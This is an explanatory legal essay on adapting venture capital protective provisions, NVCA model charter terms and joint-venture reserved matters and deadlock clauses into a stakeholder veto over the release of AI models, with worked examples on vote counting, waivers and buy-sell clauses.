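# Investor protective provisions and reserved matters as templates for vetoes over AI releases

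## What is a consent right, and who normally decides to release an AI model?

A consent right, or veto, is the right to block a specified company action by refusing to agree to it. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, usually negotiate consent rights over a list of actions, including mergers, dissolution and the issue of shares that rank ahead of their own. Partners in a joint venture draw up similar lists, whose items lawyers call reserved matters. The holder of a consent right can block these actions, but it cannot make the company act and does not run the business.

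Investors want consent rights to protect their money. The other stockholders can outvote a minority investor on nearly everything, and a badly priced sale or a new class of shares could wipe out what that investor paid. AI developers raise capital from the same kinds of investor, which suggests that someone concerned with safety could hold a similar right to refuse the release of a model. Release here means making the model available outside the company that developed it. Whether a right designed to protect money can also protect against a dangerous release depends partly on who makes the decision when nobody holds a veto.

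### The board manages, and stockholders vote on little

Most venture-backed companies in the United States incorporate in Delaware. Under section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law (Delaware Code, *Directors and Officers*), a board of directors manages the corporation's business and affairs, or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document, and Wilson Sonsini's *What are the NVCA Model Legal Documents?* describes it as publicly filed.

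Directors normally act by majority vote. They set long-term strategy and hire and fire the senior executives, who handle the rest. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that, under the business judgment rule, judges will not second-guess a business decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. A stockholder who thinks a product launch is reckless therefore cannot win in court by arguing that it is unwise, though directors may not break the law for profit.

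Stockholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger, selling substantially all the company's assets, or dissolving the company. Launching a product is part of the "business and affairs" that the board manages, so stockholders do not vote on it.

A consent right makes an exception to this arrangement for named actions. The board still manages the company and decides whether to propose a merger, for example, but the merger cannot go ahead until the holder of the right agrees.

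Such an exception is usually attached to the company's stock. Section 151(a), in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, lets a corporation issue several classes of shares, and several series within a class, each with whatever voting powers and special rights the charter sets out. In a typical start-up, the founders and employees hold common stock and the venture investors hold preferred stock. If someone buys the company, the preferred holders can take the higher of what they paid and their proportional share of the proceeds, according to Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*, a guide to US practice by lawyers at the firm Cravath. Each financing round tends to produce a new series (Series A, then Series B). On ordinary questions, the preferred holders vote with the common holders, as if they had already converted their shares into common stock.

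A consent right attached to a class or series of stock is called a protective provision. A drafting guide in Business Law Today warns that a court will not presume that preferred stock carries any special right, so drafters have to state the right explicitly. A party who wants a consent right over AI releases therefore cannot count on a judge to infer one from general language about protecting investors.

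Companies also grant rights by contract. A stockholder agreement binds the company and some or all of its stockholders, and it is often private. There has been dispute in Delaware over how far such a contract can restrict a board, notably since Vice Chancellor Laster wrote in a 2024 case about the investment bank Moelis that market practice must give way to section 141(a).

### Public benefit corporations

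Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. In a conventional Delaware corporation, directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

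The balancing duty leaves directors wide discretion. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the court's first ruling on the duty, issued on July 29, 2026. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors through convertible debt that would raise their ownership from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal, and the court dismissed the claims. It held that PBC directors selling control do not have to seek only the best price. It also applied a statutory safe harbor, under which a director's balancing decision satisfies the duty if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

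Under that test, a PBC board that weighs the public's interest has little to fear from its stockholders, whether it then holds back a model or launches it. Members of the public cannot sue over either decision. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit, and only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue to enforce the balance (in a listed company, $2 million worth is enough if that is less). *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) reports a related complaint from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, that OpenAI had a legal obligation to put the public's interest above profit, which its planned PBC would not have by default. The PBC form therefore widens what directors may consider, but it does not let anyone outside the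 boardroom refuse a launch.

### One launch on Monday

Suppose a developer's executives have set a new model's release for Monday, and most of the board has no objection. A charitable foundation that owns some of the preferred stock thinks the model is too dangerous to release.

If the foundation holds a consent right over releases, it can block a launch by declining to sign, even with no allies on the board. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association, requires the company to get written consent or an affirmative vote before it acts, so the holder can block an action simply by not responding. Stockholders can generally use such a right in their own interest, without the duties that directors owe. The foundation cannot order more testing or choose which model the company releases instead. It can offer its consent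 in exchange for those things, but the company can refuse and leave the model unreleased.

If the foundation had a board seat instead, its director could argue against the launch and still lose by six votes to one. The director would not be the foundation's agent, either. Bennett and colleagues stress that directors designated by investors must act in what they believe to be the best interest of the company and all its stockholders. In a hybrid arrangement, a listed decision needs approval from both a board majority and a preferred director (one elected by the preferred stockholders). This gives the preferred director a veto, but the director must still use it in the interest of the company and all its stockholders. The NVCA drafters describe this arrangement as a frequent compromise between a stockholder veto and plain board approval.

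With enough seats the foundation could control the board, but that is a much larger power and a clumsier one for this purpose. OpenAI's directors used their control in November 2023 to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025) in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, nearly 670 of about 700 employees then threatened to resign, and Altman was back within days. The directors had no narrower question to contest, such as whether one product should ship. Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level AI safety committee, which would also leave such decisions to directors.

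A right to notice or consultation is weaker than a consent right. The company can tell the foundation about the launch on Friday, perhaps listen to its objections over the weekend, and go ahead on Monday. Investors commonly have rights like this. Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement* lists access to financial and operational data, and observers who attend board meetings without a vote, alongside the approval rights. Such information can be valuable, but investors in venture deals often aren't free to use it as they like. The model agreement of NVCA (2025) requires them to keep what they learn confidential, except for disclosures to their advisers, affiliates and prospective buyers of their shares, and disclosures that the law compels. It has no exception for warning the public, so a foundation bound by similar terms might know exactly what is wrong with the model and be unable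 to warn the public about it.

A power to delay only postpones a release. If the foundation can insist on thirty days, the launch happens a month later whether or not anything has changed. Venture contracts contain a similar power. Under the NVCA agreement, the company must offer new shares to its major investors before selling them to outsiders. The investors have 20 days to decide, and those who want any leftover shares have a further ten. They can make the company wait but cannot forbid the sale. A delay is much more useful if someone uses the month to run tests or repair a safeguard. If the foundation could renew the delay as often as it liked, it would in effect have a veto.

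Last, the foundation might have the power to reverse a release by ordering the company to withdraw the model. The difference between money and models matters most here, because a share issue is easier to undo than a release. The same NVCA agreement has an optional clause that lets a company issue shares first and tell its major investors up to 30 days later. They may then buy enough shares to restore their percentage, which repairs nearly all the harm. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot undo what users have already done with it. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone can copy and run, every downloaded copy will keep working after it switches off its own servers. A safety holder, meaning anyone with a veto over releases for safety reasons, therefore needs the power to refuse in advance far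 more than an investor protecting a percentage does.

### How a developer decides to release a model

Normally, staff test a new model for dangerous abilities and for the strength of its safeguards, then compare the results with the company's published safety framework. Executives then decide whether to release the model, and the board oversees them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems," covers decisions about both development and deployment. Under an earlier version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer received the report on a model's capabilities and made the final decision. Under version 3.0 (February 2026), the company publishes its risk assessment and its reasons for going ahead.

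That version does require approval from above management in one case. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger a model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the right to receive regular briefings, request outside review of risk reports, and approve the choice of reviewers.

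The briefings are a right to notice. The approval of risk reports comes closer to a consent right, but it applies only to a report in particular circumstances, and it is part of a policy that Anthropic describes as voluntary. The company issued nine versions of that policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reported that the February 2026 version removed a commitment to halt development if the company's models advanced beyond its ability to guarantee safety. Venture investors guard against such changes. One of the vetoes in the NVCA model charter covers amendments to the charter itself, so the company cannot remove the other vetoes without the investors' consent.

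Yet the investors' lists do not cover product launches. Bennett and colleagues describe the customary items as mergers and asset sales, winding up, issuing shares of senior or equal rank, harmful charter amendments, and dividends. The 2023 text of the NVCA model charter also covers matters such as debt and subsidiaries, but not the launch of a product. The closest provision is in NVCA's (2024) model investors' rights agreement, which requires a preferred director's approval for the company to sell or license material technology, "other than in connection with ordinary course product sales or licenses." A paid chatbot clearly falls within that exception. It is less clear that the exception covers publishing a model's weights for free, since this licenses a main asset to the whole world, but a developer that does so regularly would reply that this is its ordinary course of business.

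In the same 2024 text, NVCA dropped two older items that might have covered an unfamiliar AI product: changing the company's principal business and entering new lines of business. It replaced them with approval of material changes to the budget because the old phrases were ambiguous and hard to administer. A clause about "dangerous" models would have the same problem. But NVCA has been willing to name a technology when investors feared it. The 2023 model charter has an optional veto over creating or distributing digital tokens and cryptocurrency, including by a subsidiary, and a note on how to stop executives from getting around the veto by issuing tokens themselves.

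## How do venture investors obtain, exercise and waive a veto?

Investors negotiate a veto when they invest, usually for a minority stake, according to Reed Smith's *Why Do VCs Need Protective Provisions Anyway* (2016). Lawyers for the two sides commonly start from the NVCA forms, according to Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates to the Model Legal Documents* (2025). Early rounds tend to produce short lists of actions that need investor consent, because every item takes up the company's time and adds legal fees. The lists grow as the company raises more, according to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, and some companies then split them so that the more valuable series of shares have their own vetoes.

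A company adds a protective provision by amending its charter. The board adopts a resolution proposing the new text, the stockholders approve it, and the company files it with the state. Earlier investors who hold a veto over charter amendments must also agree. A foundation that joined in a late round and asked for a veto over AI releases would therefore need the consent of funds that stand to profit from those releases.

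A foreign foundation might also need the board's approval to hold a veto over a release. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) has an optional clause, which follows the US law on reviewing foreign investment for national security, that stops the company from giving foreign investors certain rights unless the board approves. One such right is involvement, "other than through the voting of shares," in substantive decisions about the use, development or release of critical technology. If the developer's model counted as critical technology, a contractual veto over its release could fall under this clause. A veto attached to shares might fall outside that wording, but the clause separately covers any right that amounts to control of the company.

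### The opening words

The protective provisions in the September 2023 text of NVCA's model charter apply while at least a stated number of preferred shares are outstanding. During that time, the company may not "effect" any listed act, directly or indirectly, without the prior consent of the requisite holders, the group with enough combined votes to give that consent. NVCA (2025) announced a further revision of the charter and four other forms in October 2025.

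The veto ends when the number of outstanding preferred shares falls below a set minimum, so that someone with a small leftover stake cannot block the whole company's decisions. The parties choose the minimum, which adjusts for stock splits. In one charter on the filings site CapEdge, the Series D veto lasts while at least 10,633,321 shares of that series are outstanding. Another charter there sets no minimum, so a single Series D share would preserve the veto.

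The words "directly or indirectly" introduce a list of ways a company might take a vetoed action, including amendment, merger, recapitalization, waiver and conversion into another type of entity. Without this wording, a company could merge into a shell whose charter contains no veto and argue that it had never amended its own charter. NVCA's drafters say they want to stop transactions that have no economic substance and serve only to defeat the terms of the preferred stock. They lengthened the list partly in response to court decisions on merger wording.

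The word "effect" is meant to settle when the company needs consent. A board normally approves a merger before it asks stockholders to vote, and under looser wording that approval could itself have breached the provision. The drafters therefore clarified that the company can prepare for an act without consent but needs consent to carry it out. They also deleted an older phrase that barred the company from consenting to a listed act. If a veto over AI releases used the same wording, a developer could train and test a model, announce a launch date and sign up customers before asking for consent. By then a refusal would be expensive, and the safety holder would be under pressure to consent.

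The investors' consent is needed in addition to any vote the law requires, so a merger may need approval from both the stockholders as a whole and the requisite holders.

The sentence ends with an optional statement that any act done without consent is "null and void ab initio," meaning that it never had legal effect. NVCA added these words because of a 2010 case in which a company issued promissory notes in breach of a preferred stockholder's consent right. The Delaware court declined to unwind the notes and held that money would compensate the investor. The wording suits notes and shares, which exist only as legal rights, but it would not retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

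The drafters deliberately left out a "no impairment" clause, a general ban on getting around the charter. They explain that Delaware courts read such clauses narrowly and that disgruntled minority investors can use them as a basis for lawsuits. They prefer specific provisions to "a vague catchall."

### What each item protects

The 2023 list has ten items, some of them optional.

| The company needs consent to | What the veto protects |
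|---|---|
| Dissolve, merge, or sell or exclusively license substantially all its assets | The price investors get when they leave, and the terms of their stock, which a merger could rewrite |
| Amend the charter or bylaws (in some versions, only in ways that harm the preferred stock) | The investors' existing rights, including the veto |
| Create or issue stock, unless it ranks below the preferred | The investors' place in the queue for payment |
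| Change the authorized number of shares | Their percentage of the company |
| Create or sell digital tokens | Their claim on value that the company might otherwise sell outside its stock |
| Buy back stock or pay dividends | Cash in the company, which could otherwise go to other holders first |
| Create or enlarge an employee stock plan | Their percentage again |
| Borrow beyond an agreed amount, or pledge assets | The company's assets, since lenders collect before stockholders |
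| Own part of a subsidiary, or sell a subsidiary's shares or main assets | All of the above, which the company could otherwise get around through a subsidiary |
| Change the size of the board or the directors' voting power | The weight of the investors' board seats |

Some items exist to fill a gap in a neighboring item. Under Delaware law, the drafters note, a veto over harmful charter amendments generally would not stop the company from creating a new series of stock that gets paid before the existing one, because the new series does not change the wording of the existing one's rights. The charter therefore lists new stock separately. Optional wording extends that item to promises of future stock, such as convertible notes. Without it, a company could commit to issuing stock before seeking the investors' consent.

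The provisions make exceptions for ordinary business. The company can buy back a departing employee's shares without investor consent if it pays no more than the original price, and the debt item can exempt equipment leases and bank credit lines. The holder of a safety veto would presumably be asked for similar exceptions, such as for bug fixes or small updates to a model it had already approved.

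The asset-sale item comes closest to covering a developer's technology. NVCA suggests that the parties might name important assets, such as intellectual property, to avoid disputes over whether selling them amounts to selling the company. They could name a model's weights. The item would then cover an exclusive license of the weights to one buyer, but probably not a chatbot subscription or a public download, because neither gives anyone exclusive rights.

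Under the token and employee stock items, approval by the board and a preferred director can replace the stockholder vote. The debt item can allow the same.

### Decisions that need a preferred director

Most of the charter list concerns events that happen a few times in a company's life. NVCA's April 2024 investors' rights agreement, a contract that the company signs alongside the charter, had a separate list of decisions that a company might face in any month. The company needed a preferred director's approval to hire or fire an executive officer or change that person's pay. It needed the same approval to lend money, guarantee debts, borrow more than the annual budget allowed, or make material changes to the budget during the year. Strategic partnerships also needed approval if the company committed more than a set sum, with $1 million as the suggested figure.

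Asking all the preferred holders to approve each executive's raise would be impractical, whereas a director already attends the meetings and sees the figures. Besides directors' duties, the drafters list two considerations for choosing between stockholder and board approval, namely that board approval is easier to get in practice and how much of the preferred stock belongs to funds whose partners sit on the board. They also mention alternatives, such as approval by a supermajority of the board or by a majority of the directors who are not managers. Nixon Peabody describes the preferred director's approval as a way to oversee major decisions without disrupting daily management.

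The budget gave this director some indirect influence over products. The company had to prepare its budget at least 30 days before the financial year began, and the parties could choose to require the preferred director's approval for it. A director worried about a planned model could then reject a budget that funded its launch. But once the budget passed, a launch within budget needed no further approval under this item, even if testing had shown the model to be dangerous.

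The list also applied only while the preferred holders had the right to elect a director "and such seat is filled." If the director resigned, the company needed no approval until a successor took the seat. The model charter leaves the choice of successor to the preferred holders, so they could lose the protection by being slow to agree on a name. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) explains that, by default, the forms now provide that the right to designate a director does not pass to a buyer of the shares.

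NVCA's October 2025 agreement no longer includes this list among its covenants. A 2015 Delaware ruling, summarized on JD Supra, had held that a requirement for a specific director's approval is valid only if it is in the charter. Nixon Peabody's December 2025 guide still counted such approvals among the common terms of an investors' rights agreement. The charter's notes suggest, as an alternative, moving some or all of the list into the protective provisions and letting the stockholders decide.

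### Counting the votes

NVCA's 2025 agreement defines the requisite holders as investors who hold a majority, or some higher agreed percentage, of the preferred stock. All series count together as one class, and each preferred share has one vote for each common share it could convert into. Shares owned by a sanctioned person do not count.

Suppose Series A has 4 million votes, Series B has 6 million and Series C has 10 million, and one fund holds all of Series C. If consent needs a majority, it needs more than 10 million of the 20 million votes. The fund has exactly half, so it cannot consent alone, but Series A and B together also have only 10 million, so they cannot consent without it. In general, where consent needs a majority of *V* votes, a holder with at least *V*/2 votes can block it alone.

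Now the company sells a Series D with 20 million votes. The total rises to 40 million, and consent needs more than 20 million. D and A together have 24 million, and D and B together have 26 million, so either pair can consent over C's objection. C has lost its veto, even though it still has its 10 million votes and its rights are unchanged. It can now block only if both A and B join it. D now has the veto C had, because the others cannot consent without it, though D cannot consent alone.

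A separate series vote would have preserved C's veto. For each listed act, the charter could require a majority of all the preferred stock and also a majority of Series C voting on its own. Series D shares would not count in the Series C vote, so C would keep its veto however many series the company sold later. The separate vote should also be required to amend the clause that creates it, since the other holders might otherwise vote to delete that clause. A charter on CapEdge protects its main list in this way, by including amendment of the list as the last item.

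C's best time to ask for this is before Series D is created. Creating the new stock requires the requisite holders' consent unless it ranks below the existing preferred, and C can still refuse then.

Raising the threshold for the whole class works less well. C has 25 percent of the votes after Series D, so the threshold would have to exceed 75 percent for C to keep its veto. At that level A and B could also block by acting together, and the next round would dilute C again. A third option is to require the consent of a named holder. In the CapEdge charter with the 10,633,321-share condition, a majority of Series D counts as consent only if it includes a particular investor, the "Series D Requisite Holder." A fourth charter, also on CapEdge, requires consent from 65 percent of Series A-2 for changes to that series' rights. Four charters are too few to show how common each device is, but companies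 have agreed to vetoes for a single series and even for a single investor.

The votes can shift without a new series. Investors often have anti-dilution protection, which lowers the price at which their shares convert if the company later sells stock more cheaply. Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling* explains that a lower conversion price means more common shares on conversion and therefore more votes. If each share in the company before Series D started with one vote, a cheap sale of common stock might lower C's conversion price from $10 to $8 and leave the other two series' conversion prices unchanged. C's 10 million shares would then carry 10 × 10/8 = 12.5 million votes out of 22.5 million, so C, which could previously only block, could now consent on everyone's behalf.

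An investor can also lose its votes by failing to pay. The model charter includes a sample "pay-to-play" provision, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock to common stock if the investor does not put enough money into certain later rounds. NVCA's October 2025 forms added a similar optional penalty for deals paid in installments. According to Foley & Lardner, an investor who misses an installment could lose the protective rights on shares it has already bought. Under either provision, a charity could lose its veto for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a foundation with a fixed endowment might be unable to keep up with a developer's later rounds.

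### Asking for consent and waiving it

The company normally has to ask investors for their consent. It describes the proposed act and circulates a consent form, and it can go ahead once holders with enough votes have signed. NVCA's 2025 agreement lets the company send stockholder notices by email. A notice takes effect immediately if emailed during the recipient's business hours, and otherwise on the next business day, but has no effect if the email bounces.

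A consent approves a particular act, while a waiver gives up a right. Under the 2025 agreement, the company and the requisite holders can waive almost any term, for one occasion or in general, before the event or after it. Their waiver binds every investor, including those who refused to sign. The company should promptly notify the investors who did not sign, but the waiver remains valid even if the company fails to do so.

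The waiver rules give minority investors some protection. A waiver must treat all investors "in the same fashion," or each investor left worse off has to agree. Only investors with a majority of the larger investors' holdings can waive rights that belong to that group alone. No one can waive a provision that names a specific investor without that investor's written consent. Waiving a right once does not waive it for the future, and an investor who is slow to complain about a breach does not lose its claim.

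A waiver that applies equally to all investors can still favor the majority. For example, the larger investors can vote to waive everyone's right to buy a share of each new stock issue, including their own, and some of them can then buy new shares anyway by separate agreement with the company. NVCA's drafters acknowledge that some investors could lose out in a round where others take part, and they offer optional wording that gives the excluded investors a partial chance to buy. A foundation with a tenth of the preferred stock would face the same risk if its release veto belonged to the class as a whole. The other funds could waive the veto for every future model, and the waiver would apply equally to all holders. Naming the foundation in the clause would prevent this.

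At each new funding round, the company and its investors usually replace the old agreement with a new one. If enough of the existing investors sign, the rest have to accept the new terms in place of their old rights.

A veto can also affect what an investor owes the company. In an installment deal, later payments fall due only when the company reaches agreed milestones, such as the launch of a "version 2.0" product, one of Foley & Lardner's examples. The firm asks what should happen if the investors' approval rights prevent the company from reaching a milestone. If a foundation had promised $50 million on the launch of a new model and also held a veto over that launch, it could refuse consent and keep its money. The developer would lose both the revenue from the model and the funding, and would have good reason to argue that the foundation had refused in order to save the $50 million.

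### When the veto ends

A preferred holder can convert its shares into common stock at any time, which ends the special rights attached to those shares. Most vetoes, however, end through a conversion that the holder does not choose individually. The model charter converts all the preferred stock into common stock at a "Qualified IPO," a first public offering that meets conditions set in the charter. Because companies have increasingly listed their shares without a traditional offering, the forms now offer the same treatment for a direct listing. Most of the contractual covenants in NVCA's 2025 agreement end at about the same time, immediately before the IPO closes.

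Losing the veto at the IPO makes sense for a venture fund. The fund wanted a veto because it held a minority stake that it could not easily sell, and after the IPO it can sell on the stock exchange. New public stockholders, who buy common stock, would also pay less for a company whose early backers could still block a merger or a loan. A safety holder that copied the standard terms would lose its veto at the IPO too, but neither reason applies to safety. The IPO gives people whom a dangerous model might harm no way to escape that risk, and the company now has public stockholders who expect growth.

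The parties can agree otherwise. While the investment bank Moelis was a listed company, a contract with its founder required the board to get the founder's consent before taking various actions. Under an optional term in NVCA's 2025 agreement, when another company buys the developer, the investors' covenants end only if the investors receive cash or publicly traded securities, or if the buyer agrees to comparable covenants. For a release veto, the parties would need to delete the condition about cash and securities, so that the veto ended only if the buyer agreed to an equivalent one.

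## How do joint ventures reserve decisions, and what happens when the parties disagree?

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own and run together. The partners often supply staff, technology or premises as well as money, and some are also customers. They want a say in how the venture operates from year to year, so their lists of reserved matters cover more ordinary business decisions than venture investors' lists do.

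In a notice on EU merger rules, the European Commission (2008) distinguishes vetoes that protect a minority investor from vetoes that give a partner joint control of a company. Vetoes over liquidation or changes to the company's statutes or capital are normal minority protections. Vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments or the choice of senior managers go further because they let a partner influence commercial strategy. Under the notice, a veto over the venture's technology can also count towards joint control where technology is central to the business, as can a veto over new product lines in markets with a lot of innovation.

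A veto over AI releases is more like a veto over new product lines than like anything on the standard venture capital list. Joint ventures are therefore the closer precedent, and their parties also have more experience handling one side's refusal.

### Building the list

CMS's *Joint Ventures* (2022), a law firm's practice note on France, recommends that a minority partner list every subject on which the partners' interests could diverge, such as profits, future funding and access to research. The partner should then decide where it needs a veto, where it needs a positive right to act, and where it can accept a majority vote. A partner worried about AI safety might want a veto over releases and a right to commission outside tests, but accept a majority vote on prices. Without the right to commission tests, it might have to guess whether to use its veto.

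The partners must also choose whether the board or the owners decide each matter. As in Delaware, owners have more freedom than directors to act in their own interest. CMS warns that a French director who favors one shareholder over the company's interest may be liable for mismanagement, although French law also penalizes shareholders who abuse a majority or minority position. A partner that might refuse a profitable launch to protect outsiders would therefore be safer refusing as an owner than through its directors.

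Some ventures nevertheless leave everything to the board. In the sample 50:50 term sheet in Baker & McKenzie's *International Joint Ventures Handbook* (2015), each partner appoints two of the four directors, and every decision needs a majority of all four, so neither partner's directors can approve anything alone. The listed decisions include the business plan, the appointment of officers, material loans, dealings with either partner, and the admission of new partners.

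The same term sheet reserves spending that is outside the ordinary course of business or above a dollar amount the partners fill in. The dollar threshold keeps small purchases off the board's agenda, but cost is a poor guide to the danger of an AI model. A developer can post a finished model's weights online for almost nothing, so a $10 million threshold would cover a new data center but not the release. A test of whether a decision is "material" would probably cover the release, but it would lead to arguments about what counts as material.

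Partners also avoid repeated requests for consent by approving a business plan. According to CMS's *Back to Basics* (2024), a guide to real estate ventures, the list of reserved matters may exclude ordinary business and anything already approved in the plan. Managers can then carry out the plan without asking again, but amending it is often a reserved matter itself.

This arrangement could leave a partner unable to block a launch it has come to oppose. Suppose both partners approve a plan in January that schedules a model launch for September, and tests in August show that the model can help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. A partner that now objects has already consented to the launch, and the other partner can veto its removal from the plan. CMS notes that a plan may set criteria for when a property development should go ahead. An AI venture's plan could likewise approve a launch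 only if the model passes specified tests.

### What partners write in practice

*Who's in Charge?* (2020), by the consulting firm Ankura, reports who had to approve 38 common decisions under 30 agreements for 50:50 joint ventures. Every agreement required both partners to approve amendments. Of the 30, 87 percent explicitly required both to approve a new partner, and the rest had the same effect because admitting one would mean amending the agreement. Partners in these ventures were more likely than partners with 40 to 49 percent stakes in other ventures to have approval rights over plans and budgets, material policies, and new partners.

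The agreements had much less to offer once the partners disagreed.

| Term for handling a deadlock | Share of the 50:50 agreements |
|---|---|
| Escalation to more senior people | 80% |
| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| At least one tailored solution, such as carrying over last year's budget | 43% |
| Carrying over last year's budget, counted separately | 30% |
| Exit from the venture, or its termination | 27% |
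| Non-binding mediation | 17% |

With a sample of 30, one agreement can change a figure by more than three percentage points. The figures also describe what lawyers drafted, so they cannot show which procedures settle disputes.

Ankura also found that 61 percent of the agreements it analyzed had no term covering decisions the partners had failed to list. It suggests adding a sentence that leaves unlisted day-to-day decisions to management. That would prevent many deadlocks, but if the partners forgot to list model releases, managers could treat a launch as day-to-day business.

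### When a launch is in dispute

Suppose a cloud company and an AI lab each own half of a venture, and their agreement makes model launches a reserved matter. The cloud company wants to launch a new model, and the lab refuses because it thinks the model is too dangerous. (The venture is imaginary, though Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint safety board.)

The agreement has to define when a refusal becomes a deadlock. Under the Baker & McKenzie term sheet, a deadlock occurs when the board has failed to agree on a material issue for a set number of months. Gardot (2019), in *To Shoot or not to Shoot*, recommends objective criteria and a final date, after which any unresolved matter counts as a deadlock. Otherwise the partners could disagree about whether they are deadlocked. Gardot, a lawyer at Airbus, was writing mainly about French law.

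In the meantime, the venture usually carries on as before. If talks fail, CMS expects the status quo to prevail, which means no launch. But Baker & McKenzie suggest that the venture may operate under its latest business plan until the partners resolve the deadlock, and Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes continuing under an old budget in the same way. If the last approved plan includes the launch, this rule favors the cloud company. It would also keep a model on sale if the lab had agreed to its release and later wanted to withdraw it.

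### Escalation, mediation and arbitration

Escalation sends the dispute to more senior people, often the two chief executives, while the launch waits. It can work because staff try harder to settle to avoid troubling their bosses. The legal-document site Paper Rock Docs points out that the chief executives may have taken part in the original decision, and that they still have to agree with each other. For a major AI model, the lab's chief executive would probably have been involved from the start, in which case escalation would add little.

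A mediator can help the partners look for a compromise but cannot impose one. The cloud company might accept a release to a few vetted customers, for example. If mediation fails, the launch is still on hold.

Resolving a deadlock can take months. *Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks*, by the lawyers Nadorff and McNeal (2020), offers a model clause with several rounds of negotiation, an expert's opinion and 60 days of mediation. If each stage takes its full time, about 225 days pass between the failed vote and the last meeting, after which the partners bid for each other's shares. The delay could give the lab time to repair a safeguard, but competitors might launch better models while the cloud company waited.

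Binding arbitration lets an arbitrator overrule the lab, so the lab's veto would last only until the ruling. Gardot considers arbitration and litigation usually costly, and ineffective when the partners need a quick answer. One agreement in Ankura's sample used a faster "baseball" procedure, in which the arbitrator must choose one partner's proposal without changing it. If the lab proposed never launching and the cloud company proposed six more weeks of testing, the lab might well lose. Both sides therefore have a reason to make moderate proposals, which could help if more testing would settle the matter but would lead to a poor outcome if the model should never be launched.

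### Asking an expert

In expert determination, the parties give a specific question to an independent specialist. Ankura describes a 50:50 aerospace and defense venture whose partners disagreed about which opportunities belonged to the venture. They created an independent director whose only power was to compare each opportunity with the contract and decide whether it fell within the agreed scope.

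An expert asked whether a model is "safe enough" would have no comparable standard to apply. Two competent specialists could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The partners could instead ask whether the model, with its safeguards on, completed more than a stated share of an agreed set of hacking tasks, which an expert with access to the model could answer. They would have to choose the tasks and the limit in advance, because once they disagreed about a launch, each partner would know which limit favored its own position.

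Nadorff and McNeal's model clause shows why the wording of the question put to an expert matters. The expert has 30 days to decide whether a proposed resolution is essential to running the company properly or achieving its purposes, and Nadorff and McNeal suggest that the company's auditor could serve as the expert. If the partners applied the clause unchanged to the disputed launch, an accountant might decide whether the business needed the new model, and nobody would assess whether it was dangerous. Even if the expert found the launch essential, it would stay on hold while the partners negotiated again.

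### Letting one partner decide

A casting vote lets one partner or director settle a tied decision immediately. Ankura considers this justifiable where a partner has special technical expertise or where its own assets are at risk. The lab could cite its expertise to ask for the casting vote on safety. That would give it more than a veto, because it could also launch a model over the cloud company's objections unless the agreement limited the vote to refusals.

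Some partners take turns holding the deciding vote. In a Middle Eastern chemicals venture that Ankura describes, the partners appoint the chair in alternate years, and the chair has a casting vote on mid-level financial matters, such as revisions of 5 to 10 percent to the operating budget and capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million. Nadorff and McNeal report the criticism that partners may stall an important decision until their own turn comes. Such a delay is a nuisance for a routine budget revision, but with an AI release it would let the cloud company get around the lab's veto. If the lab held the casting vote until December 31, the cloud company could launch the model in January.

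A "sole risk" clause lets the willing partner go ahead alone and protects the other from the costs and liabilities. Ankura found such clauses in 12 percent of 50:50 ventures and says they suit projects that the partners can separate cleanly from the main business, as in oil and gas. If an AI lab objected to a launch because it endangered other people, the clause would let its partner launch anyway, and would protect the lab from financial loss without protecting those people.

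### Buying the other partner out

A buy-sell clause ends the dispute by leaving one partner in charge. In the "Russian roulette" version, one partner names a price, and the other must either sell its stake or buy the first partner's stake at that price. If the partners own equal stakes, this should keep the price fair, because the partner naming it doesn't know whether it will be buying or selling.

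The threat works only if both partners can afford to buy. Suppose each half of the venture is worth $3 billion and the lab can raise at most $1.5 billion. The cloud company offers $1.6 billion for the lab's half. The lab would gain by buying at that price but cannot afford to, so it has to sell for $1.4 billion less than its stake is worth. In general, if each half is worth *V* and the poorer partner can raise only a smaller amount *F*, the richer partner can safely offer anything above *F*.

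A low offer can still backfire on someone who misjudges the other side's finances. Gardot describes a French case in which Sodexo, a services group, offered to buy the majority shareholder's shares in a company called Business Value Challenge. The majority shareholder then offered to buy out the minority at a price 40 percent below Sodexo's, expecting to resell to Sodexo at a profit. The minority instead bought the majority's shares and sold the whole company to another buyer. France's highest civil court upheld the buy-sell agreement.

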